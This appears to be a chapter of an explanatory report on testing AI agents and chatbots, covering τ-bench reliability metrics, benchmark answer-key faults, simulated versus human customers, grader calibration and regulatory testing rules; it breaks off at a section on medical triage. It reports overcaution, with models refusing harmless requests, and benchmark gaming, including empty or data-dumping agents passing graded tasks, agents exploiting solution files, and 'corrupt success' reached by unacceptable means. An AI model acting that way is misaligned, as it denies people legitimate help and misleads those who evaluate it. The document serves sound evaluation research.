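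Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. In the same ten runs, any group of four contains a success, so pass@4 is 100%. This measure suits a programmer who can try four versions of some code and keep the one that works, but a customer whose refund went to the wrong account isn't helped by successes in other runs.

The next table compares two agents that both succeed 80% of the time on average. Agent A has an 80% chance of solving each task. Agent B always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 60% of the time.

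| Attempts in a row | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 4 | 41% | 56% |
| 8 | 17% | 51% |

Agent B is easier to deploy, like the refund bot that failed only with gift cards. But pass^k is easy to misread. It measures how repeatable an agent's results are on a given task, and a company that wants to predict its failures over a whole day still needs the average success rate. If eight customers arrive with eight requests picked at random, the chance that all of them get what they need is 17% with either agent.

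When the benchmark came out, an agent based on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its chance of solving a retail task eight times in a row was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, that figure would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others rarely.

### Customers who act, and customers who phone

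The simulated customer in the original benchmark only talks, but a customer whose phone has lost its connection may also have to check or change settings that the agent can't access. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the agent and the simulated customer each have tools and each see only part of the situation. The agent may have to ask the customer to check a setting, understand the answer and talk her through a repair. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves.

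A program generates the telecom tasks by combining small actions, such as switching mobile data on or checking the data limit, into longer repairs. Sierra explains that each completed action leaves a trace in the simulated phone or network, so the result can be checked automatically. The simulated customer is also more constrained, because she can report only what her tools show her. This makes it harder for the language model playing her to invent a fault or claim to have restarted a phone that is still off.

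By spring 2026, models had nearly solved this domain. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a ranking of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford University database of test results, classifies the whole benchmark as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the top to separate the best models.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, from March 2026, made the job harder again with a banking domain in which the agent has to find the rules before it can follow them. The rules are spread over 698 documents on 21 kinds of product, and some of the tools the agent needs appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed card payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. GPT-5.2, the best model at release, solved about 25% of the tasks. When the researchers gave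 it the right documents, it still solved only 40%, so searching was not the main obstacle.

Scores have since doubled. In Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*, an independent ranking that includes models from August 2026 and later, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores are too close to rank the three models with confidence. The benchmark has 375 tasks, including those in the older domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a page for people running it.

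The same release added telephone calls. Speech has no punctuation, and callers have to spell out email addresses over background noise. *τ-Voice* (2026) points out that mishearing something early causes errors later in the call. The simulated caller may have an accent and a poor line, and interrupts after hearing enough. Testers can adjust how patient the caller is. Text agents solved about 54% of the tasks when they answered without reasoning first, and about 85% when they reasoned first. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI solved between 31% and 51% with clean sound and polite turn-taking, but only 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. They failed most often at verifying the caller's identity, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name can't open the account. In May 2026, Barres wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap to the non-reasoning text agents within about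 eight months.

### An agent that does nothing

In some τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) tested an agent that returns empty replies and never calls a tool. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, three percentage points more than the agent based on GPT-4o passed on the airline tasks.

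The empty agent also does the same thing every time, so it scores the same 38% on pass^8, a measure designed to reward reliability.

Zhu and colleagues also built an agent that prints all the data it can reach, which in a real shop would have shown customers each other's addresses. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks because the grader only checks whether the right figure appears somewhere in the messages.

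Their paper distinguishes two ways a test can go wrong. A test lacks task validity if an agent can succeed without the ability being tested, as the empty agent does without reading any ticket rules. It lacks outcome validity if the grade doesn't match what happened, for instance when a buggy program passes an incomplete set of checks. Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in the reporting of results.

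The refund shop avoided the worst of this problem by including customers who were owed refunds. It could still run a bot that does nothing through both batches before testing a real one. This would take almost no effort and would show how many cases such a bot can pass.

### Wrong answer keys

Other faults lowered the scores of good agents. Princeton University, which runs τ-bench for a public leaderboard, warns in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. In some, the expected result is wrong or contradicts the policy. In others, the customer's instruction is ambiguous. When the expected result contradicts the policy, an agent that follows the policy fails every time, and its makers might wrongly conclude that it can't follow policies.

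*τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that Princeton now uses the 26 remaining tasks for its main results. This removes the known errors but makes the scores less precise. A score of 80% on 26 independent tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Princeton also withdrew the results of one agent, listed in *TAU-bench Airline*, because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test.

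Sierra also corrected tasks in the airline, retail and telecom domains with the March 2026 release, and it credits many of the changes to an audit by Amazon and to contributions from users, including Anthropic. Future AGI, a software vendor, counts more than 75 fixes and notes that the 2024 collection now opens with a warning that its tasks are out of date. The fixes removed wrong expected actions and impossible constraints. A score from 2024 and one from late 2026 may therefore differ partly because the tasks changed, and a buyer who compares them needs to know which version each agent was tested on.

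### Do simulated customers behave like people?

The simulated customer is part of the test setup, but until 2026 hardly anyone had compared it with real people on these tasks. Two studies then did so by replacing the simulated customer with people while keeping the same agent and grader.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people online to play the customer in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered the full set, so the researchers could also see how much people differ from each other. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, with a success rate of up to 77.8%.

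Customers simulated by models were easier to serve than human ones. A person might begin by giving her first name and asking for help with a return, whereas a simulated customer tends to give her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite by a word count, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, people complained, while the models more often tried another approach without objecting. Testing an agent only with such customers gives it little chance to show whether it can ask for missing details, such as an order number.

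A stronger model doesn't reliably simulate customers better. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, the three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 73.5. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people scored lower still. Agents succeeded less often with these four than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' trouble following the instructions rather than to realism.

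Simulated customers matched people more closely in task outcomes than in behaviour. The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates at each level. These rates differed by 8 points on average between two groups of human customers, and by just under 10 between people and GPT-4o in the customer's role. A simulator can therefore imitate people poorly and still give a fair idea of which tasks will be hard for the agent.

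The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring on that point. It used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. The researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant did four of these tasks.

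Over all levels, American participants got what the grader wanted 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% in the simulations. But the errors partly cancelled out. On the tasks with no simulated successes, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Averaged over just these two levels, the simulation gives 30% and people give 35%, which looks like good agreement, although the simulation is off by 31 points at one level and 21 at the other. The study therefore uses a calibration error that adds up the distances without letting them cancel:

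$$ECE = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

Here $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. It comes to 26 points for the two levels and 15 points for all six.

Some of this error is probably due to chance rather than simulation. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing five runs in a row, so a repeat with the same simulated customer would also have produced a few successes at the bottom level. Chance doesn't easily explain a fall from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could account for much of it.

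The choice of simulator also affected scores. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer could raise the agent's score by about nine points by changing only the simulator.

### Differences between groups of customers

Testing with a single simulated customer gives one success rate, which hides differences between real customers. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although one of the two groups had only 22 people in that age range. The simulation's calibration error was also larger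 for the speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20 points against 12.

Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria, all aged 18 to 34, had success rates between 43% and 46%. These rates didn't differ significantly from those of Americans of the same age, but as in the police tests, the groups were too small to show that the rates are equal.

### Whose mistake was it?

The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The agent was to blame in 49% of the simulated conversations and the customer in 40%. With people, the agent was to blame in 24% and the customer in 62%.

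This makes the lower human success rates harder to interpret. Suppose a participant playing the airline customer asks for the change, hears that it is impossible and ends the chat, forgetting that she was supposed to ask for a cancellation. The grader records a failure. But a real customer has no instructions to forget, and if she doesn't ask for a cancellation, she may not want one. Some of the 14-point gap between people and the easiest simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study may come from role-playing errors like this. Some will come from vague or mistaken messages, which real customers also write and a good agent should sort out. Neither study separates the two, so a company can't tell how much of the gap to expect with real customers.

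Prompting can make simulated customers more lifelike in some respects. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the model to be less polite reduced the calibration error for the groups it had fitted worst. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to rewrite a simulator's instructions, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

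They advise using the simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain and reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order. The refund shop could run its 500 cases with a simulated customer and ask people from outside the team to play one case from each of the 50 scenarios. The shop should describe the situation and goal to them in a few words, because people who receive a full script tend to copy its phrasing.

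### What the final database leaves out

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done what they wanted. The participants' answers had almost no relation to the grader's verdicts. They rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed and 67% of those it had passed. They rated the other 33% of the passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful.

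The grader may have been wrong in some of these cases, because Zhou and colleagues used the old tasks with their faulty answer keys, but not necessarily in all of them. A customer who talks the agent into a forbidden refund will call the conversation a success, and one who is correctly refused may not. The shop needs both the database check and the customer's judgment to know whether it lost money and whether the customer would come back.

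A language model's ratings are a poor substitute for the customer's opinion. GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, and GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale's range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task success.

An agent can also reach the right final state in a way the company would not accept. It may insult the customer, read out an address before checking who is asking, or say that the law prevents a refund when only the shop's policy does. If it cancels the wrong order and then restores it, a database that stores only each order's current state will show no change, although the customer has received an alarming email and the warehouse may have stopped packing. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such cases corrupt success. Its method, applied to τ-bench, audits what the agent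 did separately from what it told the customer about the policy.

The check can also wrongly fail an agent when a problem has several good solutions. For example, the agent fails if the customer accepts a voucher but the answer key expects a refund to her card. Zhu and colleagues recommend in their checklist that benchmark builders include every acceptable final state, which is possible for a ticket change but much harder for a long complaint.

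Checking each change as the agent makes it would catch many of the hidden faults. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from Amazon, separated steps that change the database from steps that only read it. Each additional departure from the correct path in a database-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and 96% in retail tasks. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, a 96% cut in the odds leaves a chance of about 14%. The test's design partly explains this result, since the grader checks only changes to the database. The result is still useful to a company, because database-changing steps are few and a program can compare each one with the policy.

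The refund shop's rule would pass a bot that pays out 400 euros and reverses the payment two messages later, because the rule checks only the final database and the bot's promises. The team can close this gap by failing any case in which the bot calls the refund tool. Rudeness and false statements don't show up in the tool calls, so someone has to read the conversation to find them. A model can do this instead once the team has checked its verdicts against people's.

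## Business applications: choosing risks, test data and graders

The testers of the airline agent had a written policy, a database and an answer key for every task. A company that builds a language model into its own product, for example to summarise medical reports or draft emails to investors, often starts with none of these. It has to decide what could go wrong, how to measure it, which inputs to try, and who or what will judge the outputs.

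In 2025, Singapore tried out ways of making these decisions for products already in use. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot that February. The pilot paired companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. More than 33 companies from ten industries took part, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The testers examined the finished applications rather than the language models inside them. A company's own instructions, documents and filters can change what a model does, so results for the model alone might not apply to the application.

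### Four choices

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot's main report, divides test design into four choices: the risk, the metric, the test data and the evaluator (the foundation's word for a grader).

Each company named the risks that mattered most to it. Most worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers, but some risks were specific to one product. Checkmate, which runs a service for checking suspicious messages, feared that fraudsters would trick the service into calling a scam genuine. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves customers of Malaysian utilities and public bodies, feared that the chatbot would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. A general benchmark probably wouldn't cover either risk well.

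The metric expresses the risk as a number. MIND Interview, which makes a tool for screening job candidates, was concerned about unfair bias, so it chose impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If the tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.75, although with groups this small the gap could be due to chance. MIND Interview's testers used ratios by sex, by race and by both together. The combined breakdown can reveal gaps that don't appear in the separate ones, as it did in the police tests.

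A metric can also fail to detect a risk. Standard Chartered, a bank, uses a model to draft emails to wealthy clients. To check that the drafts were consistent, its testers repeatedly gave the model the same input and measured the drafts' cosine similarity. This method converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Similar texts score near 1. But two emails can score near 1 even if they differ only in the word "not", or if both give the same bad advice. The testers measured accuracy separately, by how often drafts contained invented or contradictory statements.

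In most cases, testers used data specific to the application, either old records or questions a language model had written from the company's documents. They also used standard benchmarks for general risks such as toxic language, red teaming where they had to adapt their attacks during a conversation, and simulations of rare situations. For grading, testers used language models in 14 applications, human reviewers in 13, fixed rules in 10 and smaller models in 4, often in combination.

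### A case writer and an airport assistant

Two of the applications show how the choices fit together.

| Choice | Tookitaki's assistant | Changi Airport's Virtual Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Missing or wrong facts | Needless refusals, invented facts, toxic content |
| Metric | Whether key amounts, dates, names and instructions are present and correct | For refusals, the share that were mistaken |
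| Test data | 100 typical queries and altered versions of them | Large numbers of simulated scenarios, and attacks in six areas of content safety |
| Testing firms | Resaro | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval |

Tookitaki sells software for detecting financial crime, and its assistant drafts written accounts of cases. Suppose an account should include ten facts from the case records, and the draft states eight facts, seven of them correctly. Its recall is 70% (seven of the ten required facts), and its precision is 87.5% (seven of the eight stated facts). Testers should report the two figures separately, because leaving out a payment and misstating one can do different kinds of damage.

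Resaro also altered the queries, for instance by injecting numerical and logical errors. Such an error may change the right answer, unlike the place name changes that Ribeiro and colleagues made in tweets. If a tester changes one payment from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars, the payments no longer add up to the stated total, and a good draft would point this out. A grader that only compares the figures in the draft with those in the input would pass a draft that copied the error without comment.

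Changi Airport's assistant answers questions by searching a set of documents. Its testers counted a refusal as false if the question was within the assistant's remit and the documents held the answer, and they measured what share of all refusals were false. That share depends partly on how many questions fall outside the remit. Suppose 900 passengers ask questions the assistant should answer and 100 ask questions outside its remit. If it refuses 45 of the first group and 90 of the second, 45 of 135 refusals, or 33%, are false. If 200 people ask questions outside the remit and it refuses 180 of them, the share falls to 20%, though the assistant still wrongly refuses 45 passengers. Dividing false refusals by the number of questions the assistant should answer gives 5% in both cases, which is a better measure of how it treats passengers.

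The main report describes these methods but gives no failure rates for the two applications, and the pilot's published findings are mainly about testing itself. Few companies had enough historical data to test with. TechNode Global reports that IMDA recommended involving subject experts throughout because the pilot showed that risks depend on the industry, use, culture and language. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that language models are necessary as graders but people must design them carefully and calibrate them, and that simpler graders are sometimes enough.

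IMDA followed the pilot with a starter kit for testing such applications. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, describes the kit as voluntary guidelines. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has since published advice on testing whole systems. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), this advice covers realistic test environments and representative data, and recommends metrics that reflect how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. Such metrics would help testers catch agents that leave a database in the correct final state but get there in an unacceptable way.

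### Writing tests without old data

A company with no records can have a language model write its test cases. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes a system from Apple that needs only the technical description of an agent's tools, which gives each tool's name, purpose and inputs. A model uses this description to write a user's request, the tool calls a good agent should make, and invented outputs for the tools to return. It then tries to extend the request into a longer conversation.

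The researchers generated 337 scenarios for seven sets of tools, including those for the messaging service Slack and the database Redis. Only 54 became conversations with more than one turn. A second model gave the tool calls an average score of 0.91 out of 1, and about a third of the results got a perfect score. A grader from another company gave almost the same average for the tool calls but rated the conversations' coherence 0.16 lower, so the coherence scores depend heavily on the grader.

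The most common fault was a wrong value in a tool call. The generated calls also serve as the answer key, so one wrong value can make a correct agent fail the test. If the refund shop's key listed order 1024 but the customer had asked about order 1042, a bot that used the correct number would fail. The shop would also have to supply its policy separately, because the refund tool's description may list an order number and an amount as inputs but probably won't include the 30-day limit.

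### Why a refusal rate is not enough

A company that measures safety only by how often its model refuses harmful requests can get a perfect score by making the model refuse every request. In November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic warned against relying on this metric. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. A refusal may not change the likelihood of harm.

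In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm, where a model that refuses every question scores well on refusals but offers no support and directs nobody to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details that would enable an attack. It advises measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

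Scale AI's *Fortress* is a benchmark on national security and public safety. Experts wrote more than 1,010 prompts designed to get dangerous help from a model, and each has a harmless counterpart. Every model receives one score for risky answers and another for refusing the harmless prompts.

The next table gives invented results for four models, and applies them to 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful.

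| Model | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 100% | 0 | 99,900 |
| Answers everyone | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Cautious | 3% | 20% | 3 | 19,980 |
| Selective | 5% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 |

The cautious model refuses 97% of harmful requests, and the selective model refuses 95%. The cautious model prevents two more harmful answers but turns away almost 18,000 more people. The rates show this tradeoff, but the better choice depends on how serious the harm is. The extra refusals may be worth it if the harmful requests are for help making a biological weapon, but hardly if they are for insulting limericks.

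In the pilot, Synapxe, which runs Singapore's HealthHub assistant, was worried about content that could harm someone's wellbeing, including their mental health. Its testers used a point scale to score how well the assistant blocked requests outside its policy. If they gave full marks for blocking alone, they would reward an assistant that ended a conversation with a distressed person. They would need to score separately whether the assistant referred that person to someone who could help.

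Anthropic also objects to single-prompt tests, because people often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Even a large batch of single messages therefore can't measure this risk. Safety tests can also create risks, since some switch off the model's safeguards. After incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models access to the internet.

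### What the institutes recommend about graders

A simple program can't easily judge whether an answer was a helpful partial refusal, so testers usually use a language model as the grader. In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to treat this choice as a decision in its own right, to compare the grader's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias. Evaluators can also use several graders or several rubrics (sets of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each) and measure how well the results agree.

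The guide distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. Testers may need to prompt two models differently to see what each can do, but they should score both with the same grader and rubric. Otherwise, an apparent improvement may come from a more lenient grader. They should also use the average score to measure typical performance and the worst score to assess risk.

The Network advises running small trials before a full run and having people read transcripts throughout, especially those of failed or odd cases. Readers may find that the model misread the instructions or found a loophole, such as a file with the solution left in the test environment. The provider may also be running a degraded version of the model, which testers can detect by comparing a few results with published scores. AISI summarises advice from the French evaluation institute, INESIA, for teams with little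 money or time. These teams should first work out which results would change their next step, then begin with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

### Correcting a grader's failure rate

Suppose the refund shop uses a model as a grader to find replies that promise a forbidden refund. To validate the grader, people label 300 replies without seeing its labels, and find that 100 contain such a promise and 200 don't. The grader flags 90 of the 100 bad replies, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It passes 190 of the 200 good ones, so its specificity is 0.95.

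The shop then runs a new batch of 1,000 conversations, and the grader flags 8% of them. Some of these flags are mistakes, and the grader has missed some real promises. If $\pi$ is the true failure rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the share it flags will on average be

$$q = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

The first term is the bad replies it catches and the second is the good replies it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

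$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 3.5\%$$

The true rate is less than half the observed one. The table shows what this means for the 1,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden promise | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| No forbidden promise | 48 | 917 | 965 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The grader correctly passes 95% of good replies, but good replies are so common that the ones it wrongly fails outnumber the real failures it finds. If the shop's limit for the failure rate were 5%, the bot would exceed it on the observed rate but meet it on the corrected rate.

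But the corrected rate is uncertain. The shop estimated specificity from only 200 replies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98. The formula gives a failure rate of zero at 0.92 and 6.8% at 0.98. With all the sampling errors included, the margin is about 4 percentage points either side of 3.5%, which is too wide to tell whether the rate is under the 5% limit. About three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling more good replies would narrow the margin more than running more conversations would.

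The formula can also produce a negative rate. If the grader had flagged only 4% of the batch, the result would be about −1%. A negative rate can occur by chance, or because the new batch is easier for the grader than the labelled sample. The grader's sensitivity and specificity may change with the language, the topic or the model that wrote the replies, so a team that uses old values for a new kind of conversation may adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

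For the forbidden-refund batch, reading the flagged cases is more useful than correcting the failure rate for grader error. Even if the bot were perfect, a grader with this specificity would flag about 15 of the 300 cases, and someone would have to check whether any were real failures. If none were, the upper limit on the true failure rate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%, to allow for promises the grader missed.

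A simple agreement rate is a poor way to validate a grader. In the batch of 1,000, a useless grader that passed everything would agree with people 96.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the useless grader. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 agrees with people slightly less often than the useless one, at about 95%, but has a kappa of about 0.53.

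### Planting faults to test the tests

Even an accurate grader can't find a fault that no test case triggers. Software engineers check for gaps in their tests by mutation testing, in which they put a deliberate mistake into a program, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and see whether any test fails.

The refund shop could do the same by changing the bot's instructions to allow refunds for 45 days instead of 30. The case of the customer whose headphones arrived 41 days ago would expose the fault. If the shop changed the limit to 31 days instead, the suite would expose the fault only if it included a case at exactly 31 days.

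In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) applied scenario-based testing to agents in five regulated areas: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. For each area, they listed 25 requirements and wrote five faults. In one fault, the agent reports cash transactions only above $15,000 instead of the required $10,000. Three language models then wrote 180 test suites of 30 scenarios each.

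The average suite covered only 34% of the requirements for its area. Twenty-two of the 125 requirements were not covered by any suite, including those on consumer disclosures and the capital ratios banks must maintain. Every method of generating suites covered the core rules on money laundering and privacy, so generating more suites may do little to cover the neglected subjects.

Luong and Sanyal tested for the faults in two stages. A language model first read each scenario and predicted whether it should expose a given fault. Then an agent with the faulty instructions ran the scenario, and the grader checked whether the fault appeared in the agent's response. A suite detected a fault if at least one of its 30 scenarios did. The ranges in the table are for suites written by the three models.

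| Fault | Suites predicted to expose it | Suites that exposed it when run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | 32–75% | 57–72% |
| Missing regulation | 78–87% | 95–98% |
| Agent exceeds its role | 17–45% | 18–35% |
| Weakness to manipulation | 30–70% | 17–28% |
| Wrong calculation | 18–22% | 38–43% |

On average, a suite exposed about half of the planted faults. A missing required step was easily exposed, because almost any question on the right subject reveals it. Weakness to manipulation was much harder to expose, even with attacks that seemed suitable, so a team that only read through its scenarios would overestimate how well it had tested for this weakness. Calculation errors were easier to find than expected because they also appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

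In a later test with a newer model on US insurance, running the same suites twice gave the same verdict 92% of the time. Predictions made from reading the scenarios matched the results in only 54% of cases, slightly below the 55% expected by chance.

Some of the detected "faults" may have been ordinary mistakes, because the agent had all five faults at once and Luong and Sanyal didn't run an unaltered agent for comparison. The refund shop could avoid this by running the altered and unaltered bots several times each and counting a fault as detected only if the altered bot fails clearly more often.

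The grader also credited scenarios with exposing faults too often. A financial expert reviewed 50 of the predictions and rejected seven of the 25 in which the grader had given this credit, but none of the other 25. In the later test, the expert rejected five of 20 detections. Two graders from different companies agreed on 98.6% of 7,816 responses in that test, but mostly because neither flagged a fault. They agreed on about 90 of the roughly 200 responses that at least one of them flagged.

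The most serious problem was errors in the answer key. Luong and Sanyal had AI agents check the requirements against the legal sources, then reviewed the apparent errors themselves. They found that 24 of the 125 requirements misstated the rule in force, as did seven of the 25 faults. Some test suites may therefore have lost marks for not testing rules that don't exist, and the researchers warn against using the lists as a guide to the law until experts have corrected them.

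### Unsafe behaviour that benchmarks miss

A company may prefer a published safety benchmark to tests of its own. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in three such benchmarks for agents. Their method, SafeAudit, first turns each benchmark case into a rule that would have prevented the failure. For example, if an agent sent money to the wrong one of two people with the same name, the rule might require it to ask which one the user meant. They then reduce these rules to a short list that prevents all the failures in the benchmark.

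Another model then writes new cases by identifying how possible sequences of tool calls could go wrong. The users in these cases mean no harm, but they may be vague, in a hurry or happy to let the agent decide. The researchers add the benchmark's rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and discard each new case once the agent handles it safely. Any case the agent still handles unsafely after all the rules have been added counts as uncovered.

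More than 20% remained uncovered after the model wrote up to 500 new cases for each of 12 environments. The uncovered share rose as the model wrote more, so it would be hard to tell when such a search is complete.

The model chose cases likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't mean that the benchmarks miss a fifth of the dangers in real use. The main experiments also used small, inexpensive models such as GPT-4o-mini, which may fail to follow a rule even when it covers the situation. Such a failure is a weakness in the agent rather than the benchmark. A company can still use the method to find cases for its own test suite and have people judge which are realistic.

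### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified, like τ-bench, contained faults that made good systems look bad. It consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. AI developers used the benchmark for years to compare their models.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks, which its models had often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test may call a new function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

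The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI had selected tasks that were difficult for models, so the proportion of flawed tasks among the remaining 362 is probably lower. Tasks that every model fails are a good place to look for errors in an answer key, but they can't reveal tests that are too lenient, because lenient tests let wrong answers pass.

The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. If a problem's test is faulty, a correct solution written from scratch may fail, while a model that has memorized the original solution, including the function's name, will pass. The model that had memorized more would then score higher. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

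### Rules for approval

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to record what their tests have established. Each record applies to one agent as the bank has set it up, including its model version, tools and access rights. The record states what the agent may do, where, how independently and under which controls. A bank can start with its own assertions, then test the agent in its own environment, and then have an independent assessor run the same tests.

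Under this proposal, a failed minimum safety requirement blocks approval even if the agent does well on average. A new model version, an extra tool or wider access can also invalidate the record. If the shop also let the refund bot change delivery addresses, the bot's earlier results would no longer hold automatically, because no test case had covered that tool. The proposal is a working draft and leaves out other questions such as fairness and legal compliance.

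Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to test them before putting them on the market or into service, and during development where appropriate. Companies must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. Article 9 doesn't set any numerical thresholds itself. The tests must help companies find suitable ways to reduce risks and ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Companies may also test in real-world conditions.

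A tool for screening job candidates, like MIND Interview's, would normally count as high-risk if a company offered it in the EU, while the refund bot normally would not. The duties for recruitment tools were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in some products already covered by EU safety laws, such as toys, apply from 2 August 2028.

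## Medical chatbots: written cases compared with real users

People who test medical chatbots need physicians to set the right answers. The refund shop can settle a disagreement about a test case by checking its policy, but testers can rarely tell from medical guidelines whether a particular wheezing patient can wait until tomorrow. Even a correct answer is useful only if the patient understands it and acts on it, which testers can't learn from the chatbot's replies alone.

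OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it handles triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 answers from three days of testing.

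### One patient in sixteen versions

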